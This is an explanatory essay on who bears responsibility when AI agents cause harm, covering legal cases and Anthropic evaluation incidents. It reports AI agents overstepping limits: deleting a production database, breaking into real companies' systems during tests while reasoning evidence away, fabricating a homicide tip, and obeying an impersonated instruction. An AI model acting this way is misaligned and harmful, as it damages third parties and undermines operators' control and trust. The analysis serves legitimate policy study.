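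Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the way the backups worked. The rental firms might also blame PocketOS. They can ask why it left a key where the agent could find it, and Crane has a good answer, since Railway gave no warning of how much the key could do. They can also ask why PocketOS had no recent copy of their bookings anywhere else. His answer here is weaker, because Railway did say in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though he complains that this was hard to find.

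PocketOS can in turn question Cursor, whose documentation described guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying a production environment. A customer who relies on a developer's advertised safeguard has a better excuse than one who never thought about safeguards. Anthropic trained the model that searched for a key and then guessed what it would delete. Crane deferred discussion of the model's role.

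When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. That may not answer the rental firms' question, because a model can write a plausible confession from the record of what happened without describing what led to the deletion. UK AISI points out that a model may delete important material because its instructions conflict or it has misunderstood them, without working against anyone's wishes. Even an accurate confession wouldn't give the rental firms anyone who could make amends.

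### When the developer is the operator

Anthropic trains Claude models and also runs them in its own tests, so it is both developer and operator. If a model does harm in one of those tests, Anthropic can't blame a separate developer or operator, but it still has to work out whether the fault lay in the training or in the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was supposed to break into a made-up target in a sealed simulation. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. At the time, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer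 to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to behave as people intend. In other words, it thought the fault lay more with Anthropic as operator than with Anthropic as developer.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had found a fourth case and replayed parts of the first three with the evidence altered. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

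Its experiments resemble the invented table but use real figures. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic kept the same model and changed what it was told.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| Evidence that the company was a long-established business | About 67% |
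| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note in the user's message that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so more evidence that it was real made no difference, but a clear instruction did. Much of the cause of its behavior therefore lies with the operator.

Anthropic also gave different models the same simulated exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software playing the tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The reasoning of the models that did harm also included correct statements that the situation was fake in some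 way, but the gap between the models is still large.

Mythos 5 was also the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. When Anthropic altered the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions under another operator, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access in a test. Although both operators ran Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, its behaviour seems to have come more from the model itself than Opus 4.7's did.

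In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's set-up. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into someone else's system. An operator whose stop command is broken can't put much weight on the fact that it was the model that broke in.

### What "the model did it" can excuse

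In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on outside websites. In one case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip ended up in spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when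 Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

If Anthropic is accused of lying, "the model did it" is a good reply. Nobody at Anthropic told the police that they had seen a suspect, and the model's tip doesn't show that anyone there thinks lightly of murder victims.

For an ordinary operator, it can excuse more than that. If a market-research firm had run the same test, it could say that it relied on the model not to invent eyewitness evidence, and that the police should take this up with the developer. Anthropic can't say that, because both the gap in the instructions and the model's tendency to make things up came from Anthropic.

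A developer can still plead ignorance. Nobody at Anthropic chose these tendencies, and Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in the break-ins. It also couldn't find a single root cause in the training. Ignorance is a reasonable excuse if the tests were as good as anyone could expect. But finding out how a model behaves is a large part of a developer's job, so it matters what the tests left out. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

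The excuse also no longer applies once a developer has seen its models carry on when they should have stopped, because the developer can't be surprised when it happens again. The false tip came five days before Anthropic began reviewing its records, so the excuse may still cover the tip. It doesn't cover the weeks in which nobody noticed the tip, because monitoring an agent is the operator's job, however the model was trained.

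Anthropic is changing the models' training as their developer, Fortune reports, and as their operator it has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it is sure that its monitoring works, according to Bot Mutiny. In July it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The "as if" leaves open whether Irregular deserves some of the blame. But from this statement the organisations that the models broke into know whom to ask, which is most of what Kiener wants from someone who takes responsibility.

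### How people divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to their story about a user and an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They recruited 160 people in the UK and the US and analyzed responses from 159. Each person read one of two versions. In one, the user orders the hack, and the developer had found in testing that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user asks only for money and then goes grocery shopping, and the developer hadn't tested the system enough to find the problem. Participants rated how much each party caused the loss and how much it was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

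| Party | User ordered the hack: cause | User ordered the hack: blame | User asked only for money: cause | User asked only for money: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI system | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Participants put a lot of blame on the developer in both versions, even when the user had ordered the crime. In the version where the user asked only for money, the three blame ratings add up to 186, so participants weren't sharing out a fixed total. But they did blame the user less when there was also a developer to blame. In the study without a developer, the same request had earned the user a rating of 50. The user's lower rating is odd, because the new story makes him look worse by mentioning that he left the system unsupervised. The AI system's rating hardly changed.

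Another study of 160 people reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack banks. Participants gave the human a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision at a human's request. A human who made the request got 50, and an AI that made it got 26.

Another 160 people read a story that described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, this description lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28.

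That last result is a good reason not to treat the ratings as a guide to who is responsible. The user did the same thing in both stories and only the description of the machine changed, so the 22-point drop can't reflect anything the user did. The stories also described the developer as negligent or worse, so the ratings don't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system thoroughly and been unlucky.

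Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explaining people's judgments, not prescribing them, but they say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI system chooses the means. A survey can't refute Matthias and Sparrow's argument, though, which was that nobody would deserve the blame, not that people would stop blaming one another. If they are right, the high ratings for developers might even be part of the problem, with developers blamed undeservedly as Elish's pilots were.

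The ratings still matter for a developer that wants to know how the public will react to an accident, and for anyone who expects to explain one to a jury.

### Sharing responsibility for a gamble

Agents often have to choose without knowing the outcome, and what they choose depends on their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, treat responsibility for such choices as shared among users, developers and AI agents. They warn that an agent with a reckless attitude to risk can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability.

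Suppose the kitchen firm's owner lets her agent settle a disputed bill of £1,000. The customer offers £600 today. If the agent refuses and insists on the full amount, there is a 70% chance that the customer pays it and a 30% chance that the firm gets nothing. Refusing is worth 0.7 × £1,000 = £700 on average, so an agent that maximises the average will refuse. An owner with wages to pay on Friday might much prefer the certain £600, even if she accepts all the agent's figures.

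Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of deciding how such an agent should choose:

- As a proxy, it represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk.
- As an off-the-shelf tool, it has an attitude to risk that the developer sets or tightly limits in order to get good results.

The source of the agent's attitude to risk helps determine whose gamble the refusal was. If the agent learned from the owner's past decisions that she likes to hold out for the full amount, the refusal reflects her attitude, and she can hardly complain when the customer walks away. If the developer fixed the agent's attitude and the owner couldn't change it, the refusal reflects the developer's choice. The owner is still answerable for choosing to use the agent, but only in the way that someone is answerable for buying a tool.

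Building a faithful proxy doesn't free the developer of responsibility, however. The developer decided to sell an agent that would copy a reckless user as readily as a prudent one, and the risks the agent takes may harm people other than the developer or the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore ask what guardrails should limit the risks that an agent takes on its user's behalf. They compare personal assistants, whose clients decide how they should work, with lawyers, who also have to follow their profession's rules. An invoice agent could reasonably combine the two roles. Its owner can decide how hard it bargains, but it shouldn't bluff about a lawsuit, however much risk the owner is willing to take.

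Listing the AI agent among those who share responsibility conflicts with the prevailing view that software can't be responsible for anything. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on including the agent. If responsibility isn't a fixed total, removing the agent leaves no share that has to be reassigned to someone else.

### Acts that an outsider sets off

Sometimes the person who prompts an agent's act is neither the developer nor the operator. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, someone else got an agent to delete its owner's mail server.

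Suppose a rival repair firm writes to the invoice agent, pretending to be the owner, and tells it to inform the bakery that court proceedings have begun, and the agent does so. The threat is then attributable to the rival in almost every sense. It reflects the rival's character and reasons, and the rival deserves the blame. The kitchen firm never authorised the threat, and a stranger can't extend the agent's authority by impersonating the owner.

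But the rival's guilt doesn't clear the developer or the firm. The developer's training affects how readily the model obeys a message that merely turns up in its inbox, and the firm decides whose messages the agent reads and what it can do in response. Both should know by now that strangers try this, so their precautions should guard against it. If a caretaker leaves the door to a block of flats unlocked and a burglar walks in, the burglar is to blame for the theft, but the caretaker is still answerable to the tenants for leaving the door unlocked.

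Whether the developer or the firm bears more responsibility depends on what the developer told the firm. If the developer advertised a model that ignores such messages, the firm was entitled to rely on that claim, within reason. If the developer warned that no model ignores them reliably and advised customers to have a person confirm anything about legal action, the firm has a poor excuse for skipping that step.

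An outsider can also set off an act without being responsible for it. Shambaugh prompted MJ Rathbun's attack by rejecting a software change, which he had every right to do. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had done nothing except have nearly the same name as a made-up target.

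## How have courts and legislatures decided whose act it was?

Courts usually ask whether a particular defendant accessed a computer, misled a customer or discriminated against a job applicant, rather than asking in general whose act it was. The answer depends heavily on how the legislature worded the rule, so a software company can be treated as only a toolmaker under one statute and as someone's agent under another.

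Judges and legislators may also attribute an act to someone for reasons that have little to do with what she valued or knew. A person who relies on a firm's email cannot check what the firm privately told the sender, and an injured person needs a defendant who can pay. A rule can address both problems sensibly and still make a blameless person pay.

### The rules for human agents

The law of agency covers people who act for other people. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) applies it to AI, relying on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the common law that American courts often follow.

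An agent's actual authority covers what the principal told him to do, or implied that he might do, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe he may do. Suppose the kitchen firm's owner puts a bookkeeper in charge of invoices and privately forbids him to offer discounts, but he offers the café 5% off anyway. If the café reasonably believes that he can do this, because firms usually let the person in charge of invoices make small concessions, the firm has to honour the offer as if the owner had made it herself. She could have warned the café about the ban, and the café couldn't have guessed it. But the discount isn't evidence of her values, and nobody need blame her for it.

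When an employee injures someone, courts ask whether he was doing his job. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, a cart knocked down a man in a London street, and there was evidence that the servants driving it had gone out of their way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that a master must pay if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found against the master. The *Restatement* similarly excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

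By this test, a firm would probably have to pay for a false threat by an employed debt collector, even though it never authorised him to lie, because he lied to get its bill paid. If he had reported the café to the health inspectors over a private quarrel, that would look much more like a frolic. The employer's liability resembles only one part of accountability, putting things right, and doesn't require the employer to have done anything wrong. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, chooses who does it and can insure against the losses.

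### When the agent is a program

Under the *Restatement*, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can't be an agent because it has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties.

This works well for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. An American café could therefore probably hold the firm to a discount that its AI agent had offered. As with Ludwig's banknotes, this doesn't require the software to accept anything.

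Treating the AI agent as the firm's tool works less well for harms. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence because the employee was negligent, and in law software can't be negligent. The bakery would therefore generally have to show that some person was careless, such as the owner who wrote the instruction. A firm might then reduce its liability by replacing its debt collector with software, even if the software made the same false statements. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, argue that since AI programs have no intentions, courts should hold whoever uses them to an objective standard of behaviour. A court could ask whether a careful debt collector would have sent the email, and make the firm pay if not.

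The rule about frolics is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the employee intended. A judge could ask instead whether the act served the operator's purposes. That test would cover the threat to the bakery, but it is much harder to say whose purposes an agent serves when it marks forty unpaid invoices as paid.

The phrase "the persons who use them" is also harder to apply to an AI agent than to a hammer, which usually has one user at a time. An agent may be working for a customer while the developer's servers control where it clicks, and the customer and the developer could each say that the other is using it.

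### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The shopper is the operator. Perplexity is the developer, but unlike a developer that sells a finished product, it keeps supplying instructions during each shopping trip.

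According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity decided not to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the Assistant as a human user. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

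Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal federal law against hacking. The Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

#### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to CyberScoop's quotation from her order.

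The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social media company, had users' consent to access their Facebook accounts and kept accessing them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

Wu compares Perplexity, seen this way, to a friend whom the shopper sends to the shop. The shop can still refuse to let the friend in. On this view, the visit is Perplexity's own act, even though someone else asked for it.

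The injunction never took effect because courts put it on hold during the appeal, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

#### The appeal

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, and Rijo (2026) describes its reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

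The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their ruling: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". This doesn't decide the case, because nobody had sued the Assistant. Companies count as persons under the Act, so Perplexity could still have been the one accessing the computer, with the Assistant as its tool.

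The judges ruled this out because of how the system was built. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had read "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The shopper's browser requested each page from Amazon's servers and displayed it. The Assistant read what was already on her screen, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. So the shopper was the one who entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

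Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity compared the Assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. The judges adopted neither description and held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

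*Power Ventures* did not prevent the judges from reaching this conclusion, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed permission. Ropes & Gray says that the judges found a closer parallel in *BrandTotal*, a case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither company's own servers contacted the website's.

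The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to prosecution as accomplices for telling an AI agent to buy something. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

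The result resembles attributability in the sense that applies to principals. The shopper visited Amazon in roughly the way that Ludwig's absent homeowner sold her house. The judges did not find that she did anything wrong, and one of their reasons for reading the Act narrowly was to protect people like her from prosecution. A philosopher would find this a strange way to decide who did something, since an act doesn't become yours just because attributing it to somebody else would have bad consequences. But a court applying a criminal statute has to give people fair warning, and almost no shopper would expect that asking software to find a kettle could be a federal crime.

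#### What the judges left open

The appeal came at an early stage. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. They didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization, because they didn't need to.

They also said that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. They left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. This last question matters most for developers, because nobody knows how much control would be enough.

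In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with an older one about Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. He contrasts this with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. He expects courts to look closely at what the makers of AI agents do for their users, and to treat a maker as the legal actor if it crosses a line that is "undefined and currently invisible".

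Goldman also asks whether Amazon might sue the shoppers instead, if they are the ones who access Amazon. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a shopper who uses a banned agent might be breaking a contract even if she isn't hacking. Wu notes that the terms let Amazon close such customers' accounts, but that nothing in the record suggests it has closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

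On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). On 10 September, the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit went back to the district court.

#### Whose errand was the agent running?

Wu agrees with the result but thinks the location of the software is a poor test. Many newer agents run on the provider's computers rather than the user's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If two shoppers ask for the same kettle and get it from the same page, it would be odd to say that one accessed Amazon herself but the other's AI provider accessed it, just because the second browser ran in a data centre.

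Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts would presume that the provider shares the user's permission to be on the site. The website could rebut this by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own ends. The idea comes from the rules about human agents, whose authority extends only to the purpose for which the principal gave it.

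There is some precedent for this in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. A support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who were entitled to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't violate California's computer-crime law. Wu thinks Amazon's ban similarly restricts how a shopper may visit but leaves her right to visit intact. On this view, even if Perplexity disguised the Assistant, it did so only to keep doing what shoppers had asked for.

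The test fits the moral question better than the location of a server does, because it depends on whose purposes the agent served. But it shares a weakness with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since a machine can serve several people's purposes at once. Suppose an agent finds the shopper a good kettle but prefers sellers who pay the developer a commission. It has served both her purposes and the developer's. Wu's exception applies when the provider goes beyond what is instrumental to the user's command, but buying a kettle from a favoured seller both obeys her command and makes money from her.

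Accidents are even harder to attribute. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was not acting for anyone in any useful sense, since PocketOS had not asked for the deletion and neither Cursor nor Anthropic gained from it. A presumption like Wu's would attribute the deletion to PocketOS because the developers had no project of their own. That does no harm when the only issue is whether somebody had permission to enter a website. But Wu also thinks that agency law divides responsibility for an agent's conduct according to whom it was acting for. If that rule decided who pays, operators would pay for many of the developers' mistakes.

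### A chatbot, a search engine and a hiring tool

Website owners who try to keep AI agents out are unusual plaintiffs. More often, people complain about information a company's software gave them or a decision it made about them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, and the airline refused him the money. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada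 had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as that of its operator, Air Canada. It didn't ask whether anyone at the airline had chosen the words or could have foreseen them. But when Air Canada pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct rule, the tribunal objected that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. This comes close to answerability, since the airline lost partly because it had no good answer, and it also had to compensate the customer. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the bakery could make a very similar argument about an email from the kitchen firm's address.

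In June 2026 a German court held that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own statements. German courts have generally held a search engine liable for linking to other people's pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation, but no outside author wrote the sentences in these summaries. Google also both developed and ran the software, so it had no separate developer or operator to blame.

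Sparrow and Flenady would object that Google asserted nothing, since nobody there ever considered the sentence. A court can accept this and still have a good reason for its rule, because someone whom a summary falsely calls a fraudster needs to know whom to ask for a correction, and only Google can make one. This thin kind of attributability gives a statement an owner without implying that the owner believed it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already drawn a similar distinction in 2013, when it held that Google's automatic search suggestions were its own content, but that Google generally became liable for them only once it knew that they violated someone's rights.

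*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the developer of a hiring tool. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was turned down every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the same California district court, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, the employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject.

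Judge Lin applied agency law by treating the company that makes the software as the agent and the employers as its principals. This avoids the main difficulty with treating software itself as an agent, because a company can owe duties and pay damages. She also refused to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people, because doing so could gut anti-discrimination laws.

The Ninth Circuit treated the shopper as the one who accessed Amazon, even though Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant on the site. Workday, by contrast, may be liable for screening out job applicants. The statutes explain much of the difference. The hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, while the discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents. Neither ruling was a final judgment, and Judge Lin decided only that the claims against Workday were plausible enough to continue.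 In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group.

The claims that went forward concern disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intends it. This kind of liability depends little on anyone's state of mind, so it would also reach a standard that nobody at the firm had thought about, such as the definition of a "high performer" in Walton's example. An applicant can win without showing that anybody thought less of him, if the system treated people like him worse without a good enough justification.

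### Barring one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars only one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

The statute creates no new liability, so the bakery would still have to prove its case. Other defences remain available, including that the defendant didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. The kitchen firm's owner couldn't defend herself in a Californian court just by saying that the agent sent the threat by itself, but she could argue that a sensible owner would not have expected an agent to invent a lawsuit, and that the developer never warned her.

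A defendant can still raise the knowledge condition and the division of labour between operator and developer, which any moral account would also want to consider. She can no longer end the discussion by blaming the machine. Of the three senses of responsibility, this is nearest to answerability, because each defendant has to talk about their own actions. Barring the excuse doesn't settle whether it was ever a good one, so Sparrow and Matthias could both support the statute and still believe that in some cases nobody deserves the blame.

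The wording also applies equally to developers and operators, so it doesn't determine which of them must pay, and each can blame the other without violating it.

### Compensation without blame

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is mainly about compensating people who have been hurt. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

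Matthias's original puzzle was about a machine that changes its behaviour after the manufacturer has sold it. Under the Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers its ability to keep learning, among other factors, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm this causes. If the technology is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court can presume one when she shows that it is likely.

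A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove that defence.

This is accountability without blame. A manufacturer can owe compensation for an injury that it took every reasonable step to prevent, much as Kiener's lorry driver must answer for a death he could not have avoided. The obvious reason is that the manufacturer can spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, and the injured person can't. This reason applies even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong, so having to pay is not evidence that it did.

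The Directive would help the elderly man injured by a lifting robot in Porter's example, but not the bakery, a company whose loss was legal fees. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. PocketOS couldn't use the Directive either, because it is also a company and the deleted data served its business. The Directive mostly doesn't cover operators who only use a product, so whether they must pay depends on other law.

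### The American debate over lawsuits

In the United States, the Trump administration has argued that the threat of lawsuits will improve safety more than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the administration's opponents also favor relying on existing law. *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, wants the authorities to enforce the laws they already have.

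Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor as chairman, said at a Reuters event on 25 September that people who describe AI agents in human terms are trying to shield companies from liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" to mean that firms will need records of who authorised each task and what limits they set.

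The comparison with a tool fits the invoice reminders but fits the false threat poorly, because nobody told the agent to make it. Ferguson's "someone" also leaves out whether the user or the company was using the tool, the question that divided the two courts in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

The FTC can avoid some of these difficulties because the law it enforces against unfair or deceptive business practices doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone. It can impose real costs on a firm, which resembles holding the firm accountable, but it can do so without finding the disregard for others that would justify anger.

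Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for other people's possible misuse of a tool with many legitimate uses, and the agency later cancelled the settlement under his leadership. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have decided to post the fake reviews, whereas the recent break-ins happened while AI companies were running their own models. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

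Relying on lawsuits works only if someone can be held liable. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person who intentionally accesses a computer. If an operator asks for something harmless and the agent breaks into a company's network, the operator did not intend the break-in, the developer may not have intended it either, and the agent is not a person. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

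Weil's warning describes a legal version of the responsibility gap, which a legislature can close without settling the moral argument. Stanciuc describes two ways of doing so that members of Congress had proposed by October 2026. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Liability would depend on fault, so a developer that lost such a case would usually deserve some blame. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would do more for victims, who wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company they know little about, but a verdict against a developer wouldn't show whether it had behaved badly.

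## Who should hold which oversight duties?

An oversight duty is an obligation to limit, check, stop or correct what an AI agent does. Unlike blame, it can be assigned before the agent acts.

On Kiener's view, a person who helped cause a harm must answer for it if she had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. So whoever assigns these obligations partly decides who must answer for later harms. If the restaurant supplier tells its clerk to check every statement about court proceedings, and a false one gets through, customers can properly ask her about it. If she had not been given that duty, they would have to ask her manager.

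Assigning duties can do a lot of good. The kitchen firm's owner may never realize that she ought to monitor her agent, and the simplest remedy is to tell her. It is also fairer to tell people what they must guard against before harm occurs than after.

But a manager can also assign duties to shift blame. The supplier could write in its staff handbook that the clerk is responsible for the accuracy of everything the agent sends, give her 400 emails a day to check, and cite the handbook when a café complains. A developer could similarly tell customers in its terms to check all the agent's work, while advertising the agent as a way to avoid that work.

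The handbook probably doesn't achieve what the supplier wants. Many philosophers hold that people can't be obliged to do what they can't do. If they are right, the clerk isn't obliged to check all 400 emails properly, and at most she has to check what she can and tell her manager that it isn't enough. So nobody should be assigned a duty without the time, authority and information to perform it. If someone is, the duty stays with whoever tried to assign it.

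Someone who assigns an oversight duty keeps some responsibility, even if they assign it well. Parents who hire a sensible babysitter don't have to watch the children themselves, but they still have to come home if she calls.

### Four rules for choosing who gets a duty

Economists who study law often recommend giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend £200,000 to train its model to stop inventing lawsuits, and 10,000 small firms use the model. If each firm instead spent half an hour a month checking for invented lawsuits, at £20 an hour, the total would be £1.2 million a year. The developer should do the work, even though each firm would spend only £120 a year. But only the firm knows whether it is suing a particular business, so the same rule gives the firm the duty to check that.

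A rule that gives the duty to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply may give it to the victim. The bakery could have rung the kitchen firm to ask whether it was really suing, which would have cost much less than a lawyer. Perhaps that would have been sensible, but it seems wrong to make the bakery guard against other people's software. The rule also tends to shift duties to people on low wages, since an hour of the clerk's time costs less than an hour of an engineer's.

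Under a second rule, whoever benefits from an agent has the duty to oversee it. Porter cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that a person who seeks gain must bear the risks that come with it. This is a good reason for the kitchen firm to pay the bakery's legal fee, but a weaker reason to make anyone a supervisor, because benefiting from an agent doesn't equip a person to oversee it. For example, if a daughter sets up an agent to pay her elderly father's bills, he gets most of the benefit but may not know the agent exists.

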